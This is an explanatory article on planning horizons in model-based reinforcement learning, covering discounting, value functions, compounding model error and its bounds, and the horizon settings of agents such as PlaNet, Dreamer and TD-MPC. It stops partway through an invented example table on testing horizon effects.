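# Planning Horizon and Performance in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

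## The different horizons inside a model-based agent

Model-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to decide what to do. Researchers have applied it to simulated robots, video games and board games. One of the main design choices is how many steps ahead the program should look. Looking further ahead takes more computation and relies on predictions that tend to get worse the further they extend, because each prediction becomes an input to the next (compounding error). Looking less far ahead may reduce performance. The size of the reduction depends a good deal on what the designer shortens, since papers in this field use the word "horizon" for at least five different lengths, and a single agent can contain four of them.

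### The agent, its reward and its model

The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step the agent picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed so far. An episode is one run from a starting position to a reset.

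Much of the research uses the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. The actions are motor commands, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. Other environments give rewards far less often. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) applies its agent, DreamerV3, to a Minecraft task in which the agent gets one point the first time it obtains each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, and almost nothing in between.

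The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most agents weigh early reward more heavily than late reward, using a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. The quantity to maximise, the return, is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. If every step gives a reward of 1, the discounted rewards add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 333 for γ = 0.997. Researchers use this figure as a rough measure of how far into the future the agent's objective reaches. Rewards beyond it still count, but less and less.

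A value function is a learned estimate of the future return from a given state, assuming the agent keeps following its current policy. The value of a state should equal the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows, and training moves the estimate towards that equality. Over many updates, the effect of a distant reward spreads backwards from state to state, so the estimates come to reflect that reward without the agent having to predict the whole path to it.

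The world model is the part that makes an agent "model-based". The term covers very different systems, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is. In reinforcement learning, it means more narrowly a learned predictor of the next state and reward, given the current state and an action. The "state" is usually a compact list of numbers that the agent computes from its past observations, because a single camera image rarely shows everything that matters. In one of the cart tasks, for example, the cart can slide out of view. Applying the model repeatedly to its own output gives a rollout, a sequence of states and rewards that are predicted rather than observed in the environment.

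### Planning while acting and planning in the background

An agent can use a rollout in two broad ways. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) distinguishes decision-time planning, which uses the model to select actions, from background planning, which uses it to update a policy.

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced PlaNet, an agent that is a clear example of decision-time planning. Before every action, PlaNet draws 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions, runs each through the model and adds up the predicted rewards. It keeps the best 100, fits a probability distribution to them and draws the next 1,000 candidates from that distribution. After ten rounds, or 120,000 predicted steps, it executes the first action of the resulting plan, discards the rest and plans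 again from the new observation. Engineers call this model predictive control.

Background planning goes back to Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, in which a model simulates experience and an ordinary learning algorithm trains on it. The Dreamer agents work this way. The first, introduced by Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues in *Dream to Control* (2019), starts a rollout from every state in stretches of recorded experience and lets the current policy choose the actions inside the model for 15 steps. It then adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher estimated return. A batch holds 50 sequences of 50 steps, so each update can use about 2,500 imagined trajectories. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists all four generations of Dreamer as background planning.

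DreamerV3 acts by sampling an action from its policy, with zero steps of lookahead. The policy was trained to account for long-term consequences, so counting only lookahead during action would miss all of the agent's foresight.

Many agents plan both to act and to learn. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plays board games and Atari games, searches a tree of possible futures to choose its moves and to produce targets for training its policy.

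### Five lengths that papers call "horizon"

- The planning horizon, H, is the number of model steps a planner looks ahead when it chooses an action. For PlaNet it is 12. MuZero has no single H, because its search adds one node at a time and some branches grow deeper than others. The designer sets a budget instead: Hamrick and colleagues allowed 10 simulations per decision in a small maze game, 150 in Go on a 9×9 board and 50 in most other tasks.

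- The imagination horizon is the length of the rollouts on which a policy trains. It is 15 in the original Dreamer's robot tasks and 10 in its tasks with discrete actions, such as Atari games. For DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues give 16 in the main text and 15 in the table of settings. The likely reason is that one figure includes the starting state.

- The training sequence length is how much consecutive recorded experience the world model learns from at a time. PlaNet and the original Dreamer use 50 steps and DreamerV3 uses 64. This length affects what the model can remember and how well it predicts, but it says nothing about which rewards the agent cares about.

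- The objective horizon is how far into the future rewards count in what the agent is trained to maximise, usually measured as 1/(1−γ). The settings for DreamerV3 list a "discount horizon" of 333 as well as an imagination horizon of 15, which shows how far apart the two can lie in one agent.

- The episode length is how long the environment runs before a reset. Control Suite episodes last 1,000 steps. Minecraft episodes for DreamerV3 last up to 36,000.

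These lengths don't always vary independently. The planning agent TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) uses the same symbol H for the length of its plans and the length of the sequences in its training loss. Lowering H everywhere in such an agent shortens the plan and also changes how the model learns, so either change could cause a drop in score.

An agent's objective can also cover a much shorter span than the episode. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond in Minecraft, or 24,000 actions at the game's 20 steps per second. With DreamerV3's discount of γ = 0.997, a reward that far away has a weight of roughly 10⁻³¹, which is effectively zero. DreamerV3 reaches diamonds because eleven other items give rewards along the way. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*), keeps the same discount and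 follows a fixed list of subtasks, from chopping logs to mining the diamond. So "long-horizon task" in a paper's abstract often describes the length of the episode rather than the span of the agent's objective.

### Steps of different sizes

Comparing horizons across papers also requires checking what counts as one step, because many agents repeat each chosen action several times before choosing again. PlaNet does this partly to shorten the plan it needs. It repeats each action eight times for the pole on a cart, four times for the running cheetah and twice for the walker, so its 12 planner steps cover 96, 48 and 24 environment steps respectively. Two agents that both plan 12 steps ahead can therefore differ by a factor of four in how much simulated time they cover.

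Episode lengths and discount horizons also depend on whether they are counted in decisions or environment steps. Hansen and colleagues repeat each action twice in the Control Suite, so a 1,000-step episode contains 500 decisions. If an agent repeats each action twice and discounts once per decision, γ = 0.99 gives an objective horizon of 100 decisions, or 200 environment steps.

DreamerV3 makes 20 decisions per second in Minecraft. At that rate, its imagined rollouts of 15 steps last three quarters of a second, its objective horizon of 333 steps is about 17 seconds, and its episodes run for up to half an hour.

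### What the value function adds to a short rollout

A planner with horizon H can score a candidate sequence of actions by adding up the predicted rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · r_(H−1)

Here everything after step H counts for nothing. PlaNet uses this score with no discounting at all. The alternative is to add one more term, the estimated value of the last predicted state:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · r_(H−1) + γ^H · V(s_H)

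This is the H-step return with a terminal value. Using V to stand for all later reward is a form of bootstrapping. Hansen and colleagues describe planning with and without V, and note that a planner using the rewards alone is unlikely to solve the full reinforcement learning problem, while adding V makes the score an estimate of the full objective.

If the model and the value function were both perfect, the second formula would give the same score for every H, provided the agent only follows its policy. This is because V(s₀) equals r₀ + γV(s₁) by definition, and we can keep expanding V(s₁) in the same way. In practice neither is perfect, and a longer rollout makes the score depend more on the model and less on the value function, whose error is multiplied by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, that multiplier is 0.97 at three steps and 0.86 at fifteen.

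A simple case shows how much the last term contributes. If every step gives the same reward r, the total discounted value is r/(1−γ). The first H steps contribute r(1−γ^H)/(1−γ), so the share that falls inside the rollout is 1−γ^H.

| Rollout length H | Share inside the rollout, γ = 0.99 | Share inside the rollout, γ = 0.997 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 14% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

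The value function estimates the return beyond the planned steps. An agent that plans three steps ahead with γ = 0.99 gets about 97% of its estimated return from the value function. The rollout would have to be 69 steps long for the model's predictions to account for half.

Real rewards aren't constant, so the shares vary. In a task with rare rewards, most short rollouts contain no reward, and the value function supplies the whole estimate of return. A three-step plan can also influence behaviour more than its 3% share in the table suggests, because a planner compares actions that lead to different last states. The rollout determines which states the value function evaluates, and that can decide the choice of action even when the rollout contains no reward.

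The nominal rollout length in the Dreamer agents somewhat overstates how much the model contributes. The agents score an imagined state by averaging return estimates that switch from predicted rewards to the value function after one step, two steps and so on, up to the full 15, with weights set by a parameter λ. At the original Dreamer's λ = 0.95, the full 15-step estimate gets just under half the weight for the first state of a rollout, and the average switch comes after about 11 steps.

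### A short plan and a short objective

An agent has two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 immediately, then nothing. Option B gives nothing for ten steps, then a reward of 1 on every step forever. With γ = 0.99, A is worth 1 and B is worth about 90.

A planner that looks three steps ahead and ignores everything later scores A at 1 and B at 0, so it picks A. With an accurate value function, the same planner picks B, because the return remaining three steps into B is about 93, or 90 after discounting by three steps. The planner still looks only three steps ahead and still predicts no reward for B within those steps.

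If the objective is shortened instead, by setting γ to 2/3 so that 1/(1−γ) equals 3, option B is worth only about 0.05 and the agent picks A. A better model, a 100-step plan or a flawless value function would not change this, because A is the better choice under the new objective. An accurate value function for this objective assigns almost no value to the distant rewards.

A short planning horizon therefore limits how the agent works out what to do, while a short objective horizon changes what it is trying to achieve. An agent with a short objective horizon is myopic in the proper sense. Evidence that planning over a short horizon loses little performance does not show that the same is true of pursuing a short-sighted objective.

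The two restrictions coincide when a planner has no value function. PlaNet's stated goal is to maximise the sum of rewards over the whole episode, but it makes each decision by maximising predicted reward over 12 steps. In practice, it behaves like an agent with a 12-step objective that it renews at every step. In the PlaNet paper's closing discussion, Hafner and colleagues suggested learning a value function for the rewards beyond the planning horizon, and the original Dreamer did that within the year. Hafner and colleagues explained that counting only the rewards inside a fixed imagination horizon produces shortsighted behaviour.

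### Default settings

PlaNet and two generations of Dreamer show how the lengths combine in practice.

| | PlaNet (2019) | Dreamer (2019) | DreamerV3 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead when acting | 12 steps | none | none |
| Imagined rollout in training | none | 15 steps (10 with discrete actions) | 15 steps |
| Value added after the last step | no | yes | yes |
| Discount factor γ | none | 0.99 | 0.997 |
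| Objective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | 12 steps in effect | 100 steps | 333 steps |
| Training sequence | 50 steps | 50 steps | 64 steps |
| Episode | 1,000 environment steps | 1,000 environment steps | up to 36,000 in Minecraft |

The imagined rollout stayed at 15 steps between the original Dreamer and DreamerV3, while the objective horizon more than tripled. With constant reward, the share of value inside the rollout therefore fell from 14% to about 4%. Dreamer 4 uses γ = 0.997, training sequences of up to 256 frames and hour-long episodes. Its value function also estimates rewards past the end of the imagined rollout.

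Hafner and colleagues also gave Dreamer's discount of 0.997 to PPO, a standard model-free algorithm they used for comparison. They described the value as a common choice in the literature, citing MuZero among others.

TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 both combine a short decision-time plan with a terminal value. TD-MPC (*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, 2022) also varies the plan's length during training, starting at one step and gradually increasing to H, because the model is initially too inaccurate for longer plans.

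MuZero has two more horizons besides the depth of its search. During training, the model predicts K steps forward from a real observation and is trained on its errors in reward, value and policy. The target for the value estimate is the sum of n rewards the agent received plus a discounted value from a later search. In a paper, "five-step" MuZero could refer to K, n or a limit on the depth of the search tree.

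Like Dyna, MBPO (model-based policy optimization) uses its model to generate short synthetic rollouts, and a conventional algorithm with its own value function learns from them. Rollout length limits how far ahead the model has to predict. The discount factor determines how far ahead rewards count, as it does in Dreamer.

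## How prediction error grows with rollout length

A world model that predicts a single step well can still produce a poor rollout because its errors compound. In *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error*, Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) separate two causes. First, errors carry over from one step to the next. If the model misplaces a robot's leg at step 3, the misplaced leg is part of the input at step 4. Second, the states the model generates may be unlike any of the real states it was trained on, so it makes new mistakes that it would not make from a real state.

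### From one-step error to rollout error

A short calculation shows how fast this can go. Suppose a state is a list of numbers and the model's prediction from any real state is off by at most e. Suppose also that the model stretches differences by a factor of at most L per step: if two states are a distance d apart and the agent takes the same action in both, the two predicted next states are at most Ld apart. Write E_k for the distance between the predicted and the real state after k steps. In the next step the model carries the old gap forward, which turns it into at most L·E_k, and adds a new error of at most e:

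E_(k+1) ≤ L·E_k + e

The rollout starts from a real state, so E₀ = 0. Applying the rule H times gives

E_H ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the sum is simply He. With a one-step error of e = 0.01, the bound takes these values:

| Stretch factor L | 5 steps | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 11.6 |

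The stretch factor L hardly matters over five steps, where the way to improve a rollout is to reduce the one-step error e, but over 50 steps L matters far more than anything else. L is below 1 for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, since balls released from slightly different places end up together. It is above 1 for a pole balanced on its end, because two poles that start in nearly the same position can fall in opposite directions.

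The bound describes the worst case, in which each new error is in the same direction as the earlier ones and the model multiplies the gap by the full factor at every step. Real errors partly cancel, and the range of possible states also limits how large they can get. If every number in the state lies between 0 and 1, an error of 11.6 can't occur, so a bound of 11.6 doesn't rule out any possible error.

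Many environments are random, so a model has to predict probabilities for the next state. Its error is usually measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probability the model gives to any outcome and the true probability. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves that if this error is at most ε per step, the predicted distribution of states after n steps is off by at most nε. There is no stretch factor, because total variation treats any two distinct states as completely different, however close they are. The error in predicted return grows faster, since an early error can affect all later rewards. For an undiscounted task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the paper bounds this error by H(H−1)ε/2. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1 out of a possible 15 at 15 steps, and about 12 out of a possible 50 at 50 steps.

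### When one more model step helps

When a rollout ends with a value function, making the rollout longer reduces the error from the value function but adds error from the model. This tradeoff is easiest to analyze when the task is only to estimate the return of a fixed policy.

Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model predicts the reward exactly for any state and action, its transitions have a total variation error of at most ε, and the value function is off by at most δ in every state. Let B_H be the bound on the error of an estimate that uses H model steps. With no model steps, the agent relies on the value function alone, so B₀ = δ.

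Now put one more model step in front of an H-step estimate. The old estimate applies one step later, so its error shrinks by a factor of γ. The new step brings an error of its own. At most a fraction ε of the probability goes to the wrong states, and a wrong state can change the future return by at most 1/(1−γ), the gap between a reward of 1 forever and no reward at all. Discounting by one step gives

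B_(H+1) = γB_H + γε/(1−γ)

The extra step lowers the bound when B_(H+1) is smaller than B_H, which happens when B_H is greater than γε/(1−γ)². Calling this threshold T and solving for B_H gives

B_H = γ^H·δ + (1−γ^H)·T

The bound is a weighted average of δ and T, and the weight moves from δ to T as the rollout gets longer. Each additional step therefore lowers the bound if δ is greater than T and raises it if δ is less than T.

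With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.9, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 10.

| Value-function error δ | 0 steps | 5 steps | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The threshold is very sensitive to the objective horizon. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, it rises to 99 on a scale that ends at 100, so even an almost worthless value function would beat the model. Lowering the threshold to 1% of the scale requires an ε of 0.0001. Value functions aren't necessarily the better choice, though, because they are also harder to learn for a longer objective, so δ tends to rise too. Errors in predicted reward add to the model's disadvantage. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes them in a similar bound, where an error of up to α in each predicted cost can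 put the estimate off by a further α(1−γ^H)/(1−γ).

Choosing actions is a different problem from evaluating a policy. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound for a planner that looks H steps ahead and then adds a value function, and *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates it as

loss ≤ 2/(1−γ^H) · [C + g/2 + γ^H·δ]

Here the loss is the return the agent gives up compared with the best possible policy, C is the contribution of model error, g is how far the search falls short of the best H-step plan, and δ is the value function's error relative to the best achievable return. With γ = 0.99, the value function's error is multiplied by 198 when the agent looks one step ahead, by 65 at three steps, by 39 at five and by 12 at fifteen. The multipliers are large because the agent can lose a little return with every decision. They shrink as the horizon grows, which is a good theoretical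 reason to look at least a few steps ahead.

The model-error term in this bound, C/(1−γ^H), by contrast, does not change with H if the predicted states drift by nε after n steps, as above. It equals γε/(1−γ)², which is the threshold T again. An agent that plans with the model at every decision therefore has the same worst-case performance loss from model error whether it looks one step ahead or fifty, and with a perfect search the whole bound keeps falling as the plan gets longer. *Look Before Leap* (2025) compares lookahead with acting on the value function without any model, and concludes that lookahead performs better when the value function's error exceeds the model's.

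### Why a middle length can still be best

According to the theory, an intermediate rollout length is never best if the model is equally unreliable everywhere. Yet the agents in the previous section use rollouts of 3 to 15 steps, so something other than uniform error must explain these lengths.

One explanation is that models get worse as a rollout moves away from the training data. The threshold then applies separately at each depth, so the nth model step is worth adding if δ > γε_n/(1−γ)², where ε_n is the model's error at that depth. Suppose γ = 0.9, the value function's error δ is 0.5, and the model's error starts at 0.001 and grows by 0.001 with each step. The threshold is 0.45 at the fifth step and 0.54 at the sixth, so the best rollout has five steps. The same reasoning suggests using different rollout lengths in different states. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based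 Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to estimate the cumulative model error around each state and set its planning horizon accordingly. The agent learned good policies more efficiently than their model-based and model-free baselines.

A fixed search budget also favours shorter plans, because it covers a smaller share of the possible action sequences as they get longer. This makes g in the bound above increase with H.

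The remaining explanation, overfitting, has the most developed theory. An agent with little data can find a plan that looks excellent only because of chance patterns in the data, and the number of such plans grows with the planning horizon.

### Planning with a lower discount when data are scarce

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) studies an agent that estimates a model from data, computes the best policy for that model and follows it. The task scores the agent with a fixed discount factor, γ_eval, but the agent may plan with a lower one, γ. A lower γ gives distant rewards less weight in planning than they have in the score, and the agent has no value function to make up for the difference.

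Their result bounds the return that the agent loses, in the worst starting state, compared with the best policy. For rewards between 0 and 1 and n samples of every action in every state, the following holds with probability at least 1−p:

loss ≤ (γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + 2/(1−γ)² · √(ln(2·S·A·N_γ/p)/(2n))

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The left-hand term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The right-hand term is the loss from errors in the estimated model, which grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate. Their sum is often lowest at some γ below γ_eval, and more data raises that γ.

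The bound accounts for overfitting through N_γ, the number of policies that could be optimal at discount γ if the transition probabilities could take any values. At γ = 0 there is normally only one such policy, which is to take the action with the highest immediate reward, whatever the transition data. For γ close enough to 1, N_γ is at least A^(S−2). With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, any of which might look best by chance in a small sample.

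The bound is nearly useless as a numerical prediction. With γ_eval = 0.99, the largest possible loss is 100, and the left-hand term alone is at least 90 for every γ up to 0.9. Its value depends on whether the predicted shape appears in practice.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, all scored at γ_eval = 0.99. For each problem they drew 1,000 data sets of each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories of ten random actions. The smallest size averages 2.5 observations per state-action pair. They planned with eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99. Loss followed the predicted U shape as the discount factor increased, and the best discount factor rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual problem. But the average best discount factor stayed between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, an objective horizon of two or three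 steps in a task with a horizon of 100.

That figure probably depends heavily on the kind of problem. Each action led to one of five states picked at random from ten, so the effects of a choice fade within a few steps and planning further ahead gains little. In a maze with a single reward 20 steps away, planning at γ = 0.5 would give the reward a weight of about one in a million. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) later studied this dependence for accurate models and identified properties of a problem's rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon.

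The 2015 paper also includes an experiment on limited search. The agent had an accurate simulator for RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover explores a map and collects rocks, but could simulate only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories before each decision. Episodes lasted hundreds of steps. At every simulation budget, the agent earned the highest reward with an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased with the budget.

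*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to an agent that faces a series of related tasks. The agent has only a few samples from each new task, so it combines the model estimated from those samples with the average of the models from earlier tasks. The weight on that average is 1/(σ²(1+1/t)m + 1), where m is the number of samples per state-action pair, t counts the tasks and σ measures how much tasks differ. With σ = 0.01 and m = 5, the weight exceeds 99%. If the tasks are identical, the model-error term in the paper's bound shrinks as if the agent had pooled the samples from all of them.

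In a test on 15 closely related tasks, with five samples for each state and action, the best planning discount rose from below 0.5 to above 0.7. When the tasks had little in common, it stayed near 0.5 and the past data helped little. So the best horizon depends on how good the model is, regardless of what improved it. If short planning loses little performance when data are scarce, that may change once the agent has learned more.

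### Why models do worse in practice than in theory

Model-based methods have a reputation for compounding error that their theory doesn't seem to justify. Jiang (2024) examines this mismatch in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, starting from the simulation lemma, a standard result that bounds the error in a model's estimate of a policy's return. For a uniform error ε, the bound is the threshold T from the derivation above. As a share of the largest possible return, this bound grows in proportion to the horizon 1/(1−γ). Popular model-free methods often have a worse guarantee for choosing a policy, which grows with the square of the horizon.

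Jiang's explanation is that the lemma requires a small total variation error, and most deep-learning models aren't trained to achieve that. They predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the real one. If a predicted video frame has one pixel slightly too dark, its squared error is almost zero, but its total variation error is 1, the maximum, because the frame differs from the real one. The theory then gives no guarantee about later predictions. Jiang cites earlier experiments in which models of pixel images drifted into "illegal" frames that the real system could never produce, after which their predictions often became much less accurate.

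Squared error is a sound measure when the value function is smooth. If any two states a distance d apart differ in value by at most Kd, a prediction that is off by d adds at most Kd of error in value per step. Standard linear control problems have this property, and model-based methods work well on them. The property fails near a cliff edge, where a few centimetres can determine whether a robot falls.

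The note also covers models trained only to predict rewards over several steps, an objective researchers informally call the "MuZero loss". Jiang constructs a two-step example in which chance leads to room A or room C with equal probability. Going left earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right does the opposite. A wrong model always predicts a room B, where both actions earn ½. On randomly chosen actions, the true model has an expected squared error of ½, because the room it samples differs from the real one half the time, while the wrong model has an error of only ¼. Training would therefore select the wrong model, under which the best policy has a value of ½ instead of its real value of 1.

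In a second example, the environment is deterministic, and the wrong model makes a mistake only when the agent goes right at every step. A trajectory of H random actions follows that sequence with probability (½)^H, or about one in 33,000 at 15 steps.

### Measurements of error growth

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) did an early systematic study of error growth in the small neural networks then common in robotics. They built an artificial system with three state variables and one adjustable number, ρ, which plays much the same role as L. Disturbances die out when ρ is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. They trained each model on 100 trajectories and tested it on another 100.

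When ρ was well below 1, the error did not compound and soon settled at a steady level. As ρ approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the error grew too fast to plot. Other factors mattered much less. More noise raised the error but not its rate of growth, and increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 did not speed up the compounding as long as the system stayed about equally stable. Changing the network's size and training had little effect.

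These results match the rows for L = 0.9 and L = 1.1 in the first table, and they suggest that the usable rollout length usually depends more on the environment than on the model's design. The error also levelled off in many of the simulated tasks, but Lambert and colleagues point out that this mostly happened after the predictions had become useless for control.

Newer architectures differ more from one another. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of world model on the same randomly collected episodes, without any agent or reward. Each model received 10 real steps and then predicted the next 90 from the actions alone. The recurrent model is the one inside DreamerV3. MoSim learns equations of motion, and Diffusion Forcing generates a sequence by gradually removing noise from it. The table gives the mean squared error on four of the tasks. The units differ between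 rows, so errors can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Recurrent (DreamerV3) | Transformer | MoSim | Diffusion Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning top | 341.6 | 64.1 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| Ball on a string | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Pong (Atari) | 1,095 | 546 | 2,684 | 333 |
| Go | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.138 | 0.143 |

MoSim was by far the most accurate model on simple physics and the least accurate on Pong, where the state changes abruptly. Although its error on physics was low, it grew exponentially with rollout length, while the error of the other three models depended less on length. Li and colleagues suggest that the predictions of those three gradually depend less on the starting state and more on what usually happens in the environment. On the spinning top, error fell in longer rollouts, probably because the top comes to rest and is then easy to predict.

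The recurrent model's figures are weak evidence of how DreamerV3 performs in normal use, because here the model trained on random behaviour and complete state information. In an agent, it trains on the agent's own experience, often from images.

Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, examined a published DreamerV3 model that had learned the Control Suite's walker task. They used an unusual metric, which measures how far each step of a rollout departs from continuing at constant velocity. They compared the walker's height and vertical speed in 20 imagined rollouts with those produced by the simulator's physics under the same policy. The imagined motion departed from constant velocity about 180 times as much as the simulator's motion over 16 steps, and about 30 times as much over 64.

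These ratios show that the imagined motion was much jerkier than real motion, most of all near the start. Their decline with rollout length does not mean that prediction error shrank, because the metric doesn't measure the difference between predicted and real states. The metric is an average per step, and the imagined walker moved less and less as the rollout went on, which lowered the 64-step average.

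The more informative test varied the friction of the floor across 13 levels. On slippery floors the real walker lost its footing, and its reward fell from about 650 to about 200. The metric changed with friction in the real 64-step rollouts but stayed flat in the imagined ones. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the model continues familiar movements without representing the forces behind them. They acknowledge a simpler possible explanation. The model received only five real observations before each rollout, less than one full stride, which may not have contained enough evidence that the floor was slippery. The study also covers only one task and one model.

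Rollouts are also used to predict phone and computer screens. In *Imagine to Act*, Ning, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a model that edits a phone screenshot to show the screen after the next tap or swipe. A vision-language model scored the results from 0 to 100 for accuracy, completeness, fit with the context and preservation of whatever should not change. The average score was 70.71 after one step, 64.21 after five and 48.84 after ten. Without the specialised training, the same image editor dropped from 64.00 to 29.61.

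The task is easier than it sounds because the image model also receives a separate text description of which elements should appear or disappear. When Ning and colleagues removed the description, the accuracy score for a single step fell from 68 to 22. The scoring is also noisy. One of the general-purpose editors they compared scored 34 at one step, 49 at five and 40 at ten, which compounding error alone can't explain. The decline may still have had practical effects. Adding synthetic screens to real demonstrations improved a phone-using agent on easy and medium tasks, but its success rate on hard tasks, which need long sequences of steps, fell from 13.2% to 10.5%. Ning and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of quality in long rollouts.

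### Low prediction error and good control

All of these studies measure how well a model predicts, which may not show how well an agent will plan with it. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) tested how the two are related on five robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. They trained many versions of a model on the same 500 recorded episodes per robot and gave each version to the same planner, which looked 19 to 125 steps ahead and used no value function. They had tuned the planner on the real simulator, so differences in reward came from the model.

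One comparison varied how many steps ahead the model had to predict during training. Longer training sequences kept reducing prediction error, but reward peaked at three to five steps, and it dropped on two of the robots when the sequences were very long. In another comparison, where a robot had to catch a ball in a cup, only a model with coarse time steps earned a high reward, even though its error was about ten times that of models with finer steps.

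Benechehab and colleagues found much the same in 2024 with a more flexible version of multi-step training. On most of their eight data sets, it clearly improved predictions up to 50 steps ahead when the observations were noisy. They then used the models to train agents on one task, balancing a pole on a cart. Training the models on two or four steps raised the agents' return slightly when there was no noise, but training on ten steps did not, and there was no gain with noisy observations.

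A likely reason is that a test set contains actions chosen by some earlier agent, while a planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Some actions score highly only because the model is wrong about them. In the ball-and-cup task, Lutter and colleagues' models handled collisions correctly on recorded actions, but the planner found sequences for which the models predicted that the ball would pass straight through the bottom of the cup. Averaging over several models reduces the problem but does not remove it. On the humanoid, the most complex of the five robots, planning failed with every learned model. The planner found a sequence of actions that was predicted to make the humanoid float in mid-air, and the predicted reward was too high at almost every step.

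## How to test what a shorter horizon costs

Prediction error is a poor guide to control performance, so researchers have to measure directly how much return an agent loses with a shorter horizon, by running it at several lengths and comparing returns. A single curve of return against horizon is hard to interpret because model error, weak search and missing future reward can all affect its shape. A useful test changes one length at a time and includes control runs to separate these causes.

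### Naming the horizon and choosing when to change it

The tester should first state which length varies, because "planning horizon" can mean different things. Khetarpal and colleagues define the "optimal effective planning horizon" as 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor that loses the least return. A low value of 1/(1−γ) doesn't tell us how many steps a planner with a terminal value should look ahead. In agents such as TD-MPC2, H sets both the number of planning steps and the length of the training sequences, so the tester has to split H into two settings and hold one of them fixed.

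The next choice is whether to change the horizon only when a trained agent acts or to train a new agent at each length. *HaM-World* (2026) changed it only when the agent acted, using a planning agent whose world model has a structure based on the energy equations of classical mechanics. This kind of test takes little compute, and every run uses the same network weights, so any real difference in return comes from the planner. It measures how much return an existing agent loses if someone shortens its plans.

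Retraining with a shorter horizon measures how good an agent developers could build around short plans. The result can differ from that of shortening a trained agent's plans, because the planner also chooses the actions that produce the training data. When the HaM-World agent was retrained with another sampling planner, its return fell from 184 to 166 on Cheetah Run and from 254 to 232 on Finger Spin, where a robot finger spins an object. Part of that drop may come from worse data rather than worse plans. The Dreamer agents use no lookahead when they act, so retraining is the only way to test a shorter horizon on them.

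Retraining can also fail for reasons unrelated to foresight. In *Efficient Dynamics Modeling in Interactive Environments with Koopman Theory*, Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) replaced TD-MPC's world model with one that is linear in a large learned state, and trained the agent from scratch. The linear model could use a horizon of 20 steps. The original became unstable at 20, with lower and more variable returns, so they ran it at 5. During training, the error signal passes back through every model step, and over a long sequence it can explode or vanish. Poor results at 20 steps may therefore reflect a training problem, even if a 20-step plan would be useful. One compromise is to retrain on a fixed set of recorded episodes, so that the planner can't affect the data.

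### Separating model error, search and missing reward

To find out why return changes, the tester runs every horizon with the learned model and again with the true simulator in its place, as the PlaNet paper did for its planner. Both sets of runs should also include versions with and without a terminal value. Here is an invented set of results, with returns out of 1,000:

| | 3 steps | 20 steps |
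|---|---|---|
| Learned model, no terminal value | 200 | 550 |
| Learned model, terminal value | 800 | 650 |
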